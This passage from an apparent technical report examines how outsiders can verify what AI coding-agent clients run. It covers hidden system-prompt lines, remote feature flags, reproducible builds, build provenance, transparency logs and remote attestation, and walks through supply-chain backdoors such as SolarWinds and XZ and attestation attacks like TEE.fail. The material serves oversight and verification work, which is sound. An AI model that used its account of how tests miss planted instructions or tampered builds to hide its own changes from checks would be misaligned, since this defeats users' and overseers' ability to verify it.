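Only the last of these counts as an undisclosed instruction. Anthropic had explained the lower effort setting in a message inside the product, and the March 26 fault was an accident. In its account, Anthropic doesn't mention telling users about the new prompt line when it added the line. But the line was in the client, so anyone comparing the prompts of successive versions could probably have found it.

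An output test could have missed the harm the line caused. Anthropic found no problem in its first evaluations, and only later saw a 3% drop on one evaluation in a broader set. If that means a fall from 70% to 67% of tasks solved, a tester would need about 3,800 tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it, or fewer if both versions attempted the same tasks. The change in answer length would probably have been much easier to measure.

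Anthropic says its API was unaffected, so anyone who tested Claude through the API, as most researchers do, would have found nothing wrong. The March 26 bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so the usual test, which starts a new session for every question, would also have missed it. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause, partly because an unrelated change to how the client displayed the model's reasoning hid the bug in most sessions. It credited the users who sent reports or posted reproducible examples.

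## Open source and reproducible builds

When an output test shows a difference, outsiders can look for the cause in the client's source code if it is published, instead of in minified code. They then need to know that the published code is the code that runs.

### Three separate claims

When people call an agent open source, they may mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence:

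- The source is readable, so anyone can study it.
- The released program came from that source, so the file that users download contains that code and nothing else.
- The source is harmless, so it has no backdoors or unwelcome features.

A source release only lets people read the source. A company could publish clean code but distribute a program compiled from different code, by accident or on purpose. Someone also has to read the published code to check that it's harmless, and Willison counted 844,530 lines of Rust in Grok Build and 950,933 in Codex, excluding blank lines and comments.

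Developers can connect a released program to its source through build provenance or a reproducible build. Neither is evidence that the source is harmless. Levsen (2026) points out in *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk about the Linux distribution Debian, that insecure software is still insecure when its build is reproducible.

### Build provenance

Build provenance is a signed record of which source and which build system produced a program. The SLSA specification (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) recommends a standard format for these records. Many projects sign them with Sigstore, a free service that checks the identity of whoever is running the build and issues a short-lived certificate, so the developer has no long-term private key to protect. Sigstore also enters the signature in a public log.

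The Python registry PyPI displays one of these records for gersmann's *Python SDK for Codex CLI with bundled platform binaries*, a package not connected with OpenAI. The record lists the file's hash, the GitHub repository, the commit, the workflow that ran, the type of machine it ran on and the log entry number. A user can hash the downloaded file, compare the result with the record and read the code at that commit.

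The user still has to trust the build system, because it produces the provenance record. *SoK* (Pohl, Novák and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on scripting languages, describes an attack on ultralytics, a widely used Python package for computer vision. Attackers tampered with the project's automated build on GitHub, and the package that reached PyPI contained functions that were not in the source. A provenance record for that package could have been accurate in every field, because the project's own workflow built it. *Attestation, reproducible builds, and bootstrapping* (Courtès, 2023) quotes an exchange in which Brian Behlendorf conceded that "attestation is not proof" even as he recommended SLSA.

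### How a rebuild works

A reproducible build lets outsiders check the result without trusting the original builder. It is a build process in which anyone who has the same source, build environment and instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical program. Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, express the idea as a rule about two independent builds:

src₁ = src₂ ⇒ build₁(src₁) = build₂(src₂)

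If two programs built from the same source differ, someone may have tampered with one of the builds. More often, the build depends on something besides the source, such as the time of day. Developers have to remove these innocent causes before a mismatch can serve as a warning of tampering.

The programming language Go is a good example because outsiders have checked every recent release. Its toolchain, the compiler and related programs, can download and run newer versions of itself automatically, so a tampered version could spread quickly. Cox (2023), in *Perfectly Reproducible, Verified Go Toolchains*, explains how Google's Go team made the toolchain reproducible from version 1.21 onward. A rebuild has five steps:

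1. **Fix the source, dependencies and tools.** The checker needs the exact source of the release and of everything that goes into it. For most software, the checker also needs the same compiler version. The Go team removed that requirement, partly by copying into the source the few libraries, such as those for sorting and compression, whose output could change between versions.
2. **Remove timestamps and other variation.** An archive normally records when each file last changed, so two builds a minute apart would differ. Go's build now takes the time from a file in the source. It also shortens folder paths, clears the builder's user ID and sorts lists that would otherwise come out in random order.
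3. **Compile independently.** Google builds each release on a Linux machine and a Windows machine, and stops the release if the archives differ. An outsider repeats the build on a machine that Google doesn't control.
4. **Strip the vendor's signatures.** Outsiders can't recreate a signature without the vendor's private key, so they remove it from the published program before comparing.
5. **Compare hashes.** If the hashes match, the programs are identical. If they don't, a tool such as diffoscope unpacks both files and lists the differences.

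agwa.name's *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (2025) describes Source Spotter, a service that independently checks Go's toolchains. Its developer does not work at Google and once helped make Debian's packages reproducible. For each new toolchain, Source Spotter downloads the source, compiles it on a rented cloud machine and compares the result with the hash in Go's public log. By October 2025 it had reproduced all 2,672 toolchains since Go 1.21.0, for every supported operating system and processor.

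macOS won't run the toolchain on users' machines without a signature from a key that Apple has approved, and Google can't share its key. Source Spotter therefore strips the signatures from Google's Mac files and compares what is left. The check depends on the stripping code, because code that removed too much could remove a backdoor along with the signature. Source Spotter's developer reused Google's stripping code and at first admitted to having "no clue" what it did, but later learned enough about Mac program files to be confident in it.

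Small differences in how software is built can also prevent a rebuilt copy from matching the published one. Google accidentally built one version of Go 1.21.0 for ARM processors with a different setting from later releases, and Source Spotter could reproduce it only by using the same setting.

A build can match perfectly and still contain a backdoor. A compromised compiler could insert one into everything it compiles, including the next version of the compiler, and every rebuild with that compiler would match. To guard against this, the developer of Source Spotter started from an early Go version written in C, compiled it with two unrelated C compilers on two Linux systems, and worked up through later versions. The final output was byte-for-byte identical each time.

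Google could also give Source Spotter different source code than it gives everyone else. Source Spotter publishes the hash of each source archive it uses so that others can compare it with the hash of their own copy.

### How often rebuilds match

Success rates vary widely, and researchers measure success differently. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, studied Nix, a system that builds each package in a sandbox containing only the dependencies it declares. They rebuilt packages 709,816 times, using 17 snapshots of the Nix package collection taken between 2017 and 2023. More than 99% of the packages compiled. Between 69% and 91% matched the original bit for bit, depending on the snapshot, and this share rose over time. Build dates embedded in the files caused about 15% of the mismatches.

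Each rebuild took its source and dependencies from Nix's official cache, which let the researchers test every package separately. However, a compromised compiler in the cache would have produced matching results.

Debian's rates are higher, after more than a decade of work. In May 2026, Levsen reported that 97.2% of packages for ordinary PC processors in forky, Debian's next release, were reproducible, with 512 source packages still failing. For packages that run on any processor, the rate was 98.3%, with 419 failing. The rate for security updates to the current release was lower, at 82.7%, although only 15 source packages failed.

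The same month, Debian began requiring reproducible builds for new software, after long recommending them. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that the project would block new packages that nobody can reproduce, and existing packages that stop being reproducible, from entering the next release. Older packages that have never been reproducible can stay for now, and maintainers can ask for exceptions.

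Debian's figures come from rebuilding its distributed packages under the conditions recorded for the original build. A separate stress test, run by the Reproducible Builds project, varies those conditions to find hidden dependencies. The project lists 36,485 packages (95.4%) in Debian's forky release for PC processors as reproducible under that test. Gevers argues that rebuilding the distributed packages matters more to users because it covers the programs they run.

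Software releases become harder to rebuild as they age. In its July report, Reproducible Builds (2026) summarizes a study by Nanni and colleagues of F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps. They tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had once reproduced. They succeeded with 83%, and 94% of those rebuilds were still identical to the originals, which is about 78% of the full set. In three-quarters of the failures, a dependency had disappeared. Checking an agent's client by rebuilding it is therefore more likely to work soon after its release.

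A published figure makes JavaScript packages on npm, the registry that carries Claude Code, look more reproducible than they are. Pohl and colleagues describe an experiment in which Benedetti and colleagues sampled 4,000 packages from several languages. All of the JavaScript packages they tested were reproducible without changes, compared with 12.2% of the Python ones. But the experiment ran only npm's packing command, which puts files into an archive. It skipped the scripts that translate, bundle and minify the code beforehand, and a client like Claude Code depends on those steps.

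The Python result was low mainly because of how the package manager set file permissions. After the researchers changed this and fixed the build's timestamps, 98% of the Python packages were reproducible.

That experiment compared the researchers' own builds with one another. In a July 2026 study, Dietrich and White ran a harder test, comparing rebuilds with the files users download from PyPI. They started with 12,180 popular releases and excluded those with compiled components, which left 10,449. Two automated tools, Oracle's Macaron and Google's OSS Rebuild, built 68.0% and 56.5% of the releases, respectively. Only 15.4% of Macaron's rebuilds and 19.1% of OSS Rebuild's were identical to the published files.

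Many of the mismatches had harmless causes. Dietrich and White wrote a program that ignores differences covered by a fixed set of rules. Among rebuilds that used the same source as the original, it classified 60.2% of Macaron's and 78.9% of OSS Rebuild's as equivalent. The program makes automatic checks more useful, but anyone who relies on it also has to trust its rules.

| Collection | What researchers tried to rebuild | Share that built | Share identical |
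|---|---|---|---|
| Nix, 2017–2023 | 709,816 package builds | Over 99% | 69–91%, depending on the snapshot |
| Debian forky, May 2026 | Distributed packages for PC processors | Not reported separately | 97.2% |
| F-Droid, 2018–2026 | 18,904 app versions that had once matched | 83% | 94% of those that built |
| PyPI, Macaron | 10,449 releases without compiled components | 68.0% | 15.4% of rebuilds |
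| PyPI, OSS Rebuild | The same 10,449 releases | 56.5% | 19.1% of rebuilds |

The high reproducibility rates come from projects that designed their build systems to be reproducible or spent years fixing packages one by one. If a vendor has done no such work, an outsider's first attempt to compile its agent will probably not match the released binary, and the mismatch will be poor evidence of tampering.

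A distributor can also alter a program after the developer has built it. In October 2025, Reproducible Builds (2025) reported that Google's Play Store had broken reproducible builds for the messaging app Signal.

### SolarWinds and XZ

The 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds shows what a rebuild can catch. Attackers broke into the company and put malware on the server that compiled Orion, its network-management product. Whenever a build started, the malware replaced one source file with a backdoored version, then restored the original when the build ended. SolarWinds signed the result, and up to 18,000 customers downloaded it. Checking the source repository or the signature would have revealed nothing, because the repository stayed clean and the signature was genuine.

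An independent rebuild on an uninfected machine could have exposed the attack, because the clean source would have produced a different program from the one SolarWinds shipped. Provenance would have helped less, because a record from the infected server could have listed the correct source. Because Orion was proprietary, only SolarWinds or an auditor with access to the source could have done the rebuild. The build would also have had to be reproducible enough for the backdoor to stand out among harmless differences.

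The same test would not have caught the XZ attack of 2024. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux distributions include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent about two years gaining trust within the project, became a co-maintainer, and then hid a backdoor in two parts. The malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The script that extracted it during a build was only in the release archive, the package of source files that distributions download and compile.

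Anyone who rebuilt XZ from that archive would have got the same backdoored program, with matching hashes, because the backdoor was in the archive's source. A rebuild from the repository would have left the backdoor out, because the repository lacked the script that activated it.

Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra script, but such differences are common. Pohl and colleagues cite a study of 93,252 Python release files in which 65% differed from the linked repository, often because developers process their files before packaging them. Finding the right version to compare can also be hard. The July 2026 report by Reproducible Builds describes VCAligner, a program that matches a release to a commit by its contents. On 2,984 Python packages, the usual method of relying on version labels failed for 15%, which would have left auditors with more than 10 million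 commits to check. VCAligner cut that number to under 65,000.

The developer Andres Freund found the XZ backdoor by investigating why logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He was observing the program's behavior, as a tester does when recording an agent's traffic.

### Grok Build's published source

The Grok Build source that SpaceXAI released in July 2026 covers the parts that run tools, request permission and execute commands, but not the model or the company's servers, according to *Grok Build Is Now Open Source* (2026). Willison found the main system prompt in a single file, and file-editing tools adapted from two open-source agents, Codex and OpenCode.

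SpaceXAI develops Grok Build in an internal repository and periodically copies the code to a public one, according to *Grok Build*, the project's introductory page. A file named SOURCE_REV records which internal commit each copy came from. *Grok Build Is Open Source, but xAI Won't Take Your Patches* reports that the company doesn't accept outside contributions and that its stated purpose for the public copy is source transparency and local builds.

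Outsiders can't look up the internal commit that SOURCE_REV refers to, so for them it is only a label that the company attaches to the code. If a released program had the same label, that would be the company's claim that the program was built from that code, and only a rebuild could confirm it.

On July 19, *Grok Build Is Now Open Source* compared the commit reported by the official Mac program with the public source. Version 0.2.102 of the program reported commit ab5ebf69acec, which was not in the public history and did not match SOURCE_REV. The simplest explanation is that the public copy was from a different version, since a July 16 update had brought the public copy to 0.2.101, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 8adf9013a092* (2026). *Grok Build Is Now Open Source* also did not treat the mismatch as a sign of tampering.

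The more serious finding was that, at the time of the check, outsiders could not match an official Grok Build release to a public commit. The repository had no release tags, no complete recipe for reproducing the official program and no signed provenance. Apple's code signature could show that the company had distributed the Mac program, but not which source it came from. The company may have added the missing pieces since then. Tech Dev Notes recorded that it was still updating the public copy on August 16, when the version reached 1.0.5.

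The repository already fixes the version of the Rust compiler and includes build commands for macOS and Linux. To make its official build reproducible, the company would also need to tag each release, publish the build settings it uses and remove any remaining variation between builds.

A user can compile the client from the public source and run that copy. The user then knows which source the program came from and doesn't need to check whether the official version matches the public source. The user has to make sure that an automatic update doesn't replace this copy with the official version.

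The source release can't establish what happened before July. Version 0.2.93, which cereblab recorded, reported a commit that is missing from the public history, and that history began with a single commit containing the finished code. The first public copy was numbered 0.1.220-alpha.4, which matches none of the versions cereblab tested. Nobody outside the company can compare the code from before and after the uploads stopped.

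The published code still contained parts of the upload system. Willison found a file for sending data to a Google Cloud bucket and a session-state upload function that now only returned a hard-coded error message. Open Source For You instead reported that a setting on the company's servers had disabled the upload code. The company could reverse a server setting without releasing a new version of the client, but removing a hard-coded error would require one.

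Both accounts could be right. A server setting did stop the uploads from the 0.2.93 program, while Willison was describing one function in the published source. The official program might behave like either, so a tester would have to inspect it. Searching it for the text of the fixed error message would be a quick first check. If the text were missing, that program probably wasn't compiled from the code Willison read.

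### Codex's published source

OpenAI has gone further with Codex by developing the client in a public repository and tagging each release, so a checker knows which source to compile. According to OpenAI's *Releases* (2025), the npm package has also carried a provenance badge since version 0.38.0, in September 2025. The badge links to a record that connects the package to the repository and the workflow that published it.

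OpenAI also signs the programs themselves. Rao's *feat* (2025) added Sigstore signatures for Linux on December 8, 2025. OpenAI's *Commit graph* shows that the Mac disk image is signed and has passed Apple's automated security check. These signatures let a user detect changes made to a file after signing, but they don't prove that the compiled program contains only what is in the source.

The npm record covers less than the badge might suggest. OpenAI publishes to npm in a separate job of its release process, so a careful checker would also want to trace the program from the job that compiled it to the job that packaged it. The record also applies only to the npm package. According to OpenAI's installation instructions, Codex's standalone installers download from OpenAI's own server by default and use GitHub only if that fails. Someone who installed Codex that way would have to show that their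 file is the same as one with a record.

Developers can also get Codex through OpenAI's *Codex CLI Runtime for Python SDK*, a package that OpenAI deliberately publishes without source code. The package pins an exact version of Codex, so the matching source is easy to find, but an automatic rebuilding tool that starts from the Python package would have nothing to compile.

No outsider appears to have published a rebuild that matches an official Codex program, so the evidence that the program came from the source depends on OpenAI's build process and on GitHub, which runs it. This evidence is considerably stronger than a label in a text file, because someone would have to compromise or misuse the build system to falsify it. It is weaker than the evidence for Go, which includes a successful rebuild by someone independent of Google.

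| Evidence | Go toolchain | Grok Build, July 2026 | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public source | All of it | Client only | Client only |
| Source for a given release | Public and versioned | No release tags | Tagged |
| Signed provenance | Not needed for the rebuild | None found | npm packages |
| Matching rebuild by an outsider | 2,672 toolchains | None known | None known |

### Rebuilding closed software for an auditor

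A vendor can keep its source private and still let an independent auditor rebuild the product. Shi, Wen and colleagues describe in *An Experience Report on Producing Verifiable Builds for Large-Scale Commercial Systems* how Huawei did this for three closed systems used by tens of millions of people. Huawei faced unusual pressure to prove what was in its products, including from the British centre that evaluates its equipment.

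Huawei gives the auditors a system image, such as a virtual machine, that contains the complete source code, including third-party code. The image also contains the compilers, other build tools, and documentation of every expected difference. The auditors run the build themselves and compare the result with the version ready for release. The product passes if the files are the same or if the auditors can check the explanation for each difference.

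This is a looser standard than a reproducible build, which allows no differences. Shi and colleagues call it a verifiable build. Huawei's engineers handled the differences in three ways:

- They rewrote code that caused variation, for example by removing a line that saved the current time.
- They intercepted requests for changing information during the build and returned a fixed value, so that a program asking for the time always got the same answer.
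- They left some differences in place and explained them. Digital signatures were one example, and another was a security feature that randomizes memory addresses, which had affected the contents of a database file.

The engineers could verify fewer than half of the build files in the three systems before this work, and all of them afterwards. In 2,218 open-source packages from the Linux distribution CentOS 7.8, the method raised the share of verified files from 85% to 99%. Four of the five researchers worked for Huawei, so the results for its own products are the company's account, but outsiders can repeat the CentOS experiment.

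Unlike the Go check, the audit uses build tools supplied by the vendor and requires the auditors to judge the vendor's explanations. Unless the auditors obtain the tools independently, a compromised compiler could put the same backdoor in both the vendor's build and theirs. A plausible explanation could also conceal a backdoor. The study reports how much of the software the auditors could verify, but doesn't test whether they would catch a deliberate change.

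An auditor given the source of a closed coding agent could rebuild the client and publish the hash of each released version that matched the build. Users could then compare that hash with the hash of their own copy, without seeing any source. They would have to trust the auditor's reading of the code, but not the vendor's claim that the auditor had received the right code.

An audit of one version would soon be out of date. Claude Code's version number advanced by 105 in the 89 days that its hidden marker was in the public package, and each new version has a different hash. The vendor and auditor would have to automate the rebuild, as Source Spotter does, and the auditor would still have to read whatever had changed.

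## Remote settings, server code and attestation

Even after an outsider has rebuilt a client and matched it to its source, the vendor can change how it behaves by sending it new settings or instructions, replacing it through an automatic update, or editing the prompt after the request reaches the server. Two techniques from security engineering help with these problems. A transparency log is a public, append-only record that shows whether everyone got the same release. Remote attestation is a hardware-signed statement of what code a server has loaded.

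### How Claude Code's remote flags work

Claude Code's remote flags are unusually well understood because its source leaked in March 2026. The file that handles them, reproduced in *source dump of claude code*, uses GrowthBook, a system for running product experiments. At startup, the client sends Anthropic user details, including a device ID, the operating system and, where available, the account, organization, email address and subscription type. Anthropic's server calculates every flag's value for that user and returns the results. The client saves them to disk and, during long sessions, fetches them again every six hours.

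The server decides which users get a flag, so someone reading the client code can learn that the flag exists and what it switches on, but not who gets it. The hidden marker was easier to investigate because its conditions were in the package. The flag values, however, are easy to see because they are in a configuration file on the user's machine. Two users could compare their files, and a tester could save a copy with every test.

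The description also includes the host name of any custom server the user has set in place of Anthropic's. According to a comment in the code, Anthropic otherwise has no stable way to target companies that connect through their own proxies. The leaked version came shortly before the one that introduced the marker, so the client could already report the full host name when Anthropic began encoding hints about it in an apostrophe. Unlike the description, the marker was sent inside the prompt.

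Flags can change a product's behavior as well as its appearance. openedclaude's *Telemetry privacy operations*, an analysis of the leak, found that one flag can change how often the client sends telemetry and which address receives it. *Anthropic Is Silently A/B Testing Claude Code's Plan Mode on Paying Users* describes an experiment with four variants of plan mode, in which the agent outlines its approach before writing code. Two people with identical programs could therefore have received different plans, and they could not have found the reason by comparing file hashes.

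### Checking the claims about the startup request

In *Claude Code Has a Remote Instruction Channel*, Antunovic claimed that the client contacts a "bootstrap" address at startup and inserts whatever comes back into the system prompt, and that it refreshes its flags about every 60 seconds. Both claims spread among users. The article promotes LucidShark, a tool for checking code that agents write.

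The startup request is real, and *ai-agent 0.88.0*, a software library based on the leaked source, defines its reply as having two fields, "client_data" and "additional_model_options". The second seems to be a list of models, judging by its name. minzique found that Claude Code used client data from a related address to decide, for example, whether an account could use a million-token context window. The client_data field can hold any kind of data, so it could carry instructions, but its definition does not show that it does.

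Version 2.1.150 of Claude Code nevertheless fetched instructions from Anthropic for the "heron_brook" section of its prompt. *Should Your Company Still Use Claude Code?* (2026) reports that a maintainer replied to a complaint about this on GitHub, saying that the team sometimes tests changes to the system prompt to measure quality. The maintainer named two settings that turn these experiments off. The client adds the text before it sends the request, so a user can read it in a traffic recording.

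The 60-second figure conflicts with the leaked code, where the interval is six hours for the public and 20 minutes for Anthropic's employees. Anthropic may have shortened the interval in later versions, but Antunovic gives no evidence for the 60-second figure.

*Should Your Company Still Use Claude Code?* points out that new prompt text can't override the permission rules, because the client enforces them. But flags fetched from the server can influence whether the client asks the user before it runs a command. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions, so the user approves fewer of them. According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, Claude Code needs fetched flags to start in this mode by default on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

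### Testing a client that changes remotely

A tester can turn the flags off with a setting that Anthropic added on November 6, 2026. It stops the client from fetching flags, so every flag takes its built-in default, but it leaves telemetry on. Using it makes results easier to repeat. However, most users have flags on, and the client loses more than ten features without them, so a test that finds no problems with flags off doesn't show what those users' clients do.

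Anthropic warns that features controlled by flags can be missing from the first session after an installation, because the client fetches the flags during that session. A tester who wipes the machine before every run, which is normally good practice, may therefore never see those features. It is safer to run the task in a second session, save the flag values, and repeat the task with flags off. If the behavior changes consistently, a flag is a likely cause.

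Automatic updates have to be turned off separately. One setting stops background updates but still allows manual ones, and another blocks both. The leaked code also refers to a "kill switch" flag that sets a maximum version for updates, so Anthropic can remotely influence which release a client installs.

Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* explains that a business customer's administrators can also configure clients remotely, by writing settings that every employee's client downloads at startup and checks for changes every hour. These can include hooks, which are shell commands that run automatically at certain points. Anthropic's servers deliver the settings, so the customer has to trust that they arrive unaltered.

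Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about how much warning employees get. The settings page says that people in interactive sessions see a security dialog before hooks take effect. The October 31 changelog says that settings fetched from Anthropic now apply without an approval prompt for Team and Enterprise logins. If a tester saw no dialog, the client's behavior could contradict the settings page but match the changelog.

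| Route | What it can change | What a user can check | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic updates | The whole client | Version number and file hash | Anthropic, unless the user turns updates off |
| Remote flags | Features, telemetry and experiments | Values saved on disk | Anthropic, unless the user turns fetching off |
| Managed settings | Permissions, environment variables and hooks | The client's status commands | The customer's administrators, through Anthropic's servers |
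| Server-side editing | The prompt that the model reads | Indirect signs in the answers | Anthropic |

Server-side editing is the hardest to check. Anthropic's *LLM gateway protocol* documents a harmless example. The client starts the system prompt with a short block containing the client's version and a fingerprint derived from the conversation, and Anthropic's server removes the block before processing the request. If a company's own gateway merges the block with the text that follows, the server also discards the merged text, including the rest of the system prompt. A recording of the company's outgoing traffic would then contain instructions that the model never received.

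Willison reported signs that OpenAI gives GPT-5 a hidden system prompt even when developers call it through the API. If so, testers can't treat the API as a baseline without a system prompt when they test a product such as Codex.

Other agents, including Grok Build and Cline, also have remote flags. According to *How does open code handle system prompts?*, the open-source agent OpenCode can also load instructions over the network, but it gets them from addresses in its configuration. A user who adds an address knows where the text comes from, but whoever runs that site can change the text later.

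### How a transparency log works

A vendor could send one person a special version of a client and everyone else the normal one. The special version could have a valid signature, and a researcher who inspected the normal version would find nothing wrong. A transparency log makes this much harder to hide.

The log stores a hash of every release in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until a single hash, the root, covers all of them. Suppose a log has eight releases and a user wants to confirm that it includes release 3. The log server supplies three hashes: the hash of release 4, the combined hash of releases 1 and 2, and the combined hash of releases 5 to 8. The user hashes the downloaded file to get *h*₃ and then calculates

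*h*₃₄ = H(*h*₃, *h*₄)

*h*₁₋₄ = H(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄)

root = H(*h*₁₋₄, *h*₅₋₈),

where H is the hash function. If the result equals the root that the log's operator has signed, release 3 is in the log. Finding a different file that leads to the same root is computationally infeasible.

Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so a proof for a log with *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* hashes. A million entries need 20, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes up 640 bytes. A similar short proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order, so the operator can't delete an entry without being detected.

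The protection depends on the client's updater refusing any release that isn't in the log. A vendor that wanted to target one person would then have to put the special version in the log, where anyone could see it. Independent monitors download each new entry and look for releases the vendor never announced. Source Spotter does this for Go and also rebuilds each entry from source.

The operator could still try to show the targeted user a separate copy of the log, called a split view. Users and monitors can catch this by comparing the signed roots they have received. Two different roots for logs of the same size, both signed by the operator, prove that it has cheated. NCC Group (2024) reviewed a WhatsApp system that stores users' contact data and found a split-view attack that compromised WhatsApp servers could have used to retrieve users' secrets.

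OpenAI's Sigstore signatures for Codex already go into a public log, but this restricts OpenAI only for users whose software checks the log before running a new version.

A log entry doesn't prove that a release is harmless. The version of Claude Code that introduced the hidden marker was distributed to everyone as the same public package, so a log would have recorded it as an ordinary release. A log of client releases also leaves out flag values, so a vendor could send everyone the same program and use flags to make it behave differently for one person.

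### Remote attestation in Private Cloud Compute

A transparency log can list the software that a company says it runs on its servers, but users can't download those servers to check. Remote attestation connects the log to a running machine. The best-known example is Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the system that handles Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. It works as follows:

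1. Apple records the hashes of each server release, its measurements, in a public transparency log.
2. When a server starts, security hardware in its Apple-designed chip measures the software as it loads.
3. The hardware signs a statement that contains the measurements and a public encryption key. Only that server has the matching private key.
4. Before sending a request, the user's device checks that the signature comes from genuine Apple hardware and that the measurements match a release in the log.
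5. The device encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can read it. If none pass, it sends nothing.

Without the encryption key in step 3, Apple could have an uncompromised server produce the statement and a different server receive the data. Requests also pass through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address. This makes it harder to steer a particular person's requests to a compromised server.

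Mortensen (2025), in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, contrasts a company's promise about data, such as a zero-retention policy, with technical limits on what its service can do. If Private Cloud Compute works as designed, users' devices won't send data to servers running software that isn't in the log, so Apple can't switch to software that stores requests without first adding it to the log.

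Outsiders can inspect much of the software. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's commitment to publish the software image of every production build. Apple may take up to 90 days after a release enters the log to do so, which means devices may trust a release before researchers can examine it. Apple has also published the source code of some components, including the one that creates and checks attestations, but under a license that limits its use. Researchers have to reverse engineer the rest, and they would need a reproducible build to confirm that an image was built from particular source code.

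### What reviewers found in WhatsApp's system

Meta built a comparable system, Private Processing, so that WhatsApp users can have an AI model summarize encrypted messages without Meta being able to read them. It uses AMD processors and Nvidia graphics chips that isolate a program from the rest of the server, according to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised October 2026). Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) requires any attempt to weaken the protection to either stop the system from working or become publicly discoverable.

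Meta uses Cloudflare to keep the transparency logs and Fastly to relay users' requests, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025). For Private Cloud Compute, Apple makes the chips, runs the servers and writes the software that checks them, so users depend on one company for more of the system than Meta's users do.

The WhatsApp logs cover both server images and hashes of the model's prompts. The vendor of an agent scaffold could likewise log hashes of the instructions that its servers add. A hash doesn't disclose the text, but it can show that everyone gets the same prompt. It can also show whether a leaked copy is accurate, since changing even one character would give a different hash.

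| | Private Cloud Compute | WhatsApp Private Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Apple | AMD and Nvidia |
| Server operator | Apple | Meta |
| Server software | Images of every production build, plus source for some components | Server images recorded in Cloudflare's log |
| Prompts | Not a separate log entry in Apple's description | Hashes recorded in Cloudflare's log |
| Relay | Run by another company | Run by Fastly |

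The security company Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks reviewing WhatsApp's system before launch. Its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 problems, eight of them high severity. One of the eight was that an attestation didn't prove it was recent, so an attacker could present an old one from a server that was sound when it signed. The usual remedy is for the user's device to send a random number that the server must include in its signed reply.

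Less severe problems involved privacy. Two changes of encryption keys could have revealed who sent a request. A service that gives one person a unique key can recognize any message encrypted with it, even after a relay has removed the sender's address.

Meta fixed the vulnerabilities that broke the privacy model, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). The review is good evidence that attestation can work in a large AI service, but also that a first implementation is likely to have serious flaws. Outsiders who only checked that the measurements matched the log would have missed many of the flaws the review found.

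### Limits of attestation

Attestation covers only what the hardware measures. Trail of Bits concluded that every unmeasured input can become a vulnerability. For example, an approved program might read an unmeasured configuration file when it starts, and a line in that file might make it load extra code or save its input. The server would then leak data even though its measurement was correct.

Remote flags and prompts are inputs of this kind unless the vendor includes them in the measurement or logs them separately. Private Cloud Compute has settings that can change while a server is running. Apple's security guide has an appendix on the components that read these settings, according to the contents list captured by ConductAtlas. Publishing which components read them helps researchers check what each setting can do. For a coding agent, attesting the program but not the prompt would leave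 out much of what users want to check.

Attestation also relies on the chip maker, because anyone who obtained the maker's signing keys could make a false statement that passes every check. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory. They extracted attestation keys from a fully updated Intel server and could then forge its statements. They also recovered secret keys from programs running under AMD's protection.

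Intel and AMD say that their products aren't designed to resist such physical attacks. This is a significant gap for users who want protection from the company that runs the data center, because its staff can reach the machines. Apple tries to reduce the risk by photographing the components of each Private Cloud Compute server before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors later checks. Users can't repeat those checks, so they have to trust the people who did them.

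The software that checks the attestation is part of a closed product, the iPhone's operating system in Apple's case and the WhatsApp app in Meta's. An update could weaken or remove the check, and outsiders would have to inspect that update with the same methods they use for any other client.

### Whether coding agents use attestation

The major coding agents' clients apparently don't check a server's code before sending it prompts. An interception proxy can't produce a valid attestation for the vendor's software, so a client that checked for one would refuse to connect or would encrypt its prompts with a key the proxy doesn't have. But in the traffic recordings, testers used proxies to read requests from Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Grok Build. The latest recordings of the first three date from October 2026. These were ordinary connections on particular versions, so they don't rule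 out a special arrangement for some customers or attestation that a vendor uses only internally.

Attestation would suit some parts of a scaffold better than others. Cursor's prompt-assembly server is a good candidate because it takes the client's data and produces text for the model. Cursor could publish the server's program, log its prompt templates and have the client check both before sending any code. This would directly address the possibility of undisclosed instructions.

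Attestation with a public log would also limit how vendors experiment. A test with four prompt variants would need four public log entries, and users would want to know how the server assigns people to each variant. Logging hashes instead of text would keep the prompts private but still show how many variants there were and when they changed. Vendors that screen requests for abuse would have to put the screening program inside the measured system, or let data leave that system and document when this happens.

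Attestation is harder to apply to cloud agents. In the web version of Claude Code, it could confirm which software started the session, but the agent then downloads and runs code that nobody measured in advance. The vendor would need to isolate that code from the attested parts. Attestation also wouldn't protect anything the agent sent to another company's server.

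## Third-party audits with inside access

Most of the methods so far can't show what happens inside the vendor's servers. Attestation can show more, but only if the vendor builds it into the product. A vendor can also let an auditor read its source code, logs and internal records and publish conclusions. Users then depend on someone else's judgment of evidence they can't see, so it matters what the auditor examined and who set the terms of the audit.

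### Four kinds of audit

Companies use the word "audit" for several kinds of work. The table compares four of them, using the example of whether turning off a switch stops the Grok Build client from uploading code, as many users assumed.

| Audit | What the auditor sees | What the auditor samples | What the auditor signs | Would it test the switch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls report, such as SOC 2 | The company's list of controls, and records of whether staff followed them | Changes, accounts and tickets | An opinion on the controls | Only if the company listed the switch as a control |
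| Source-code security review | Source code, and sometimes a test system | The riskiest parts of one version | A list of vulnerabilities | Only if the client asked about it |
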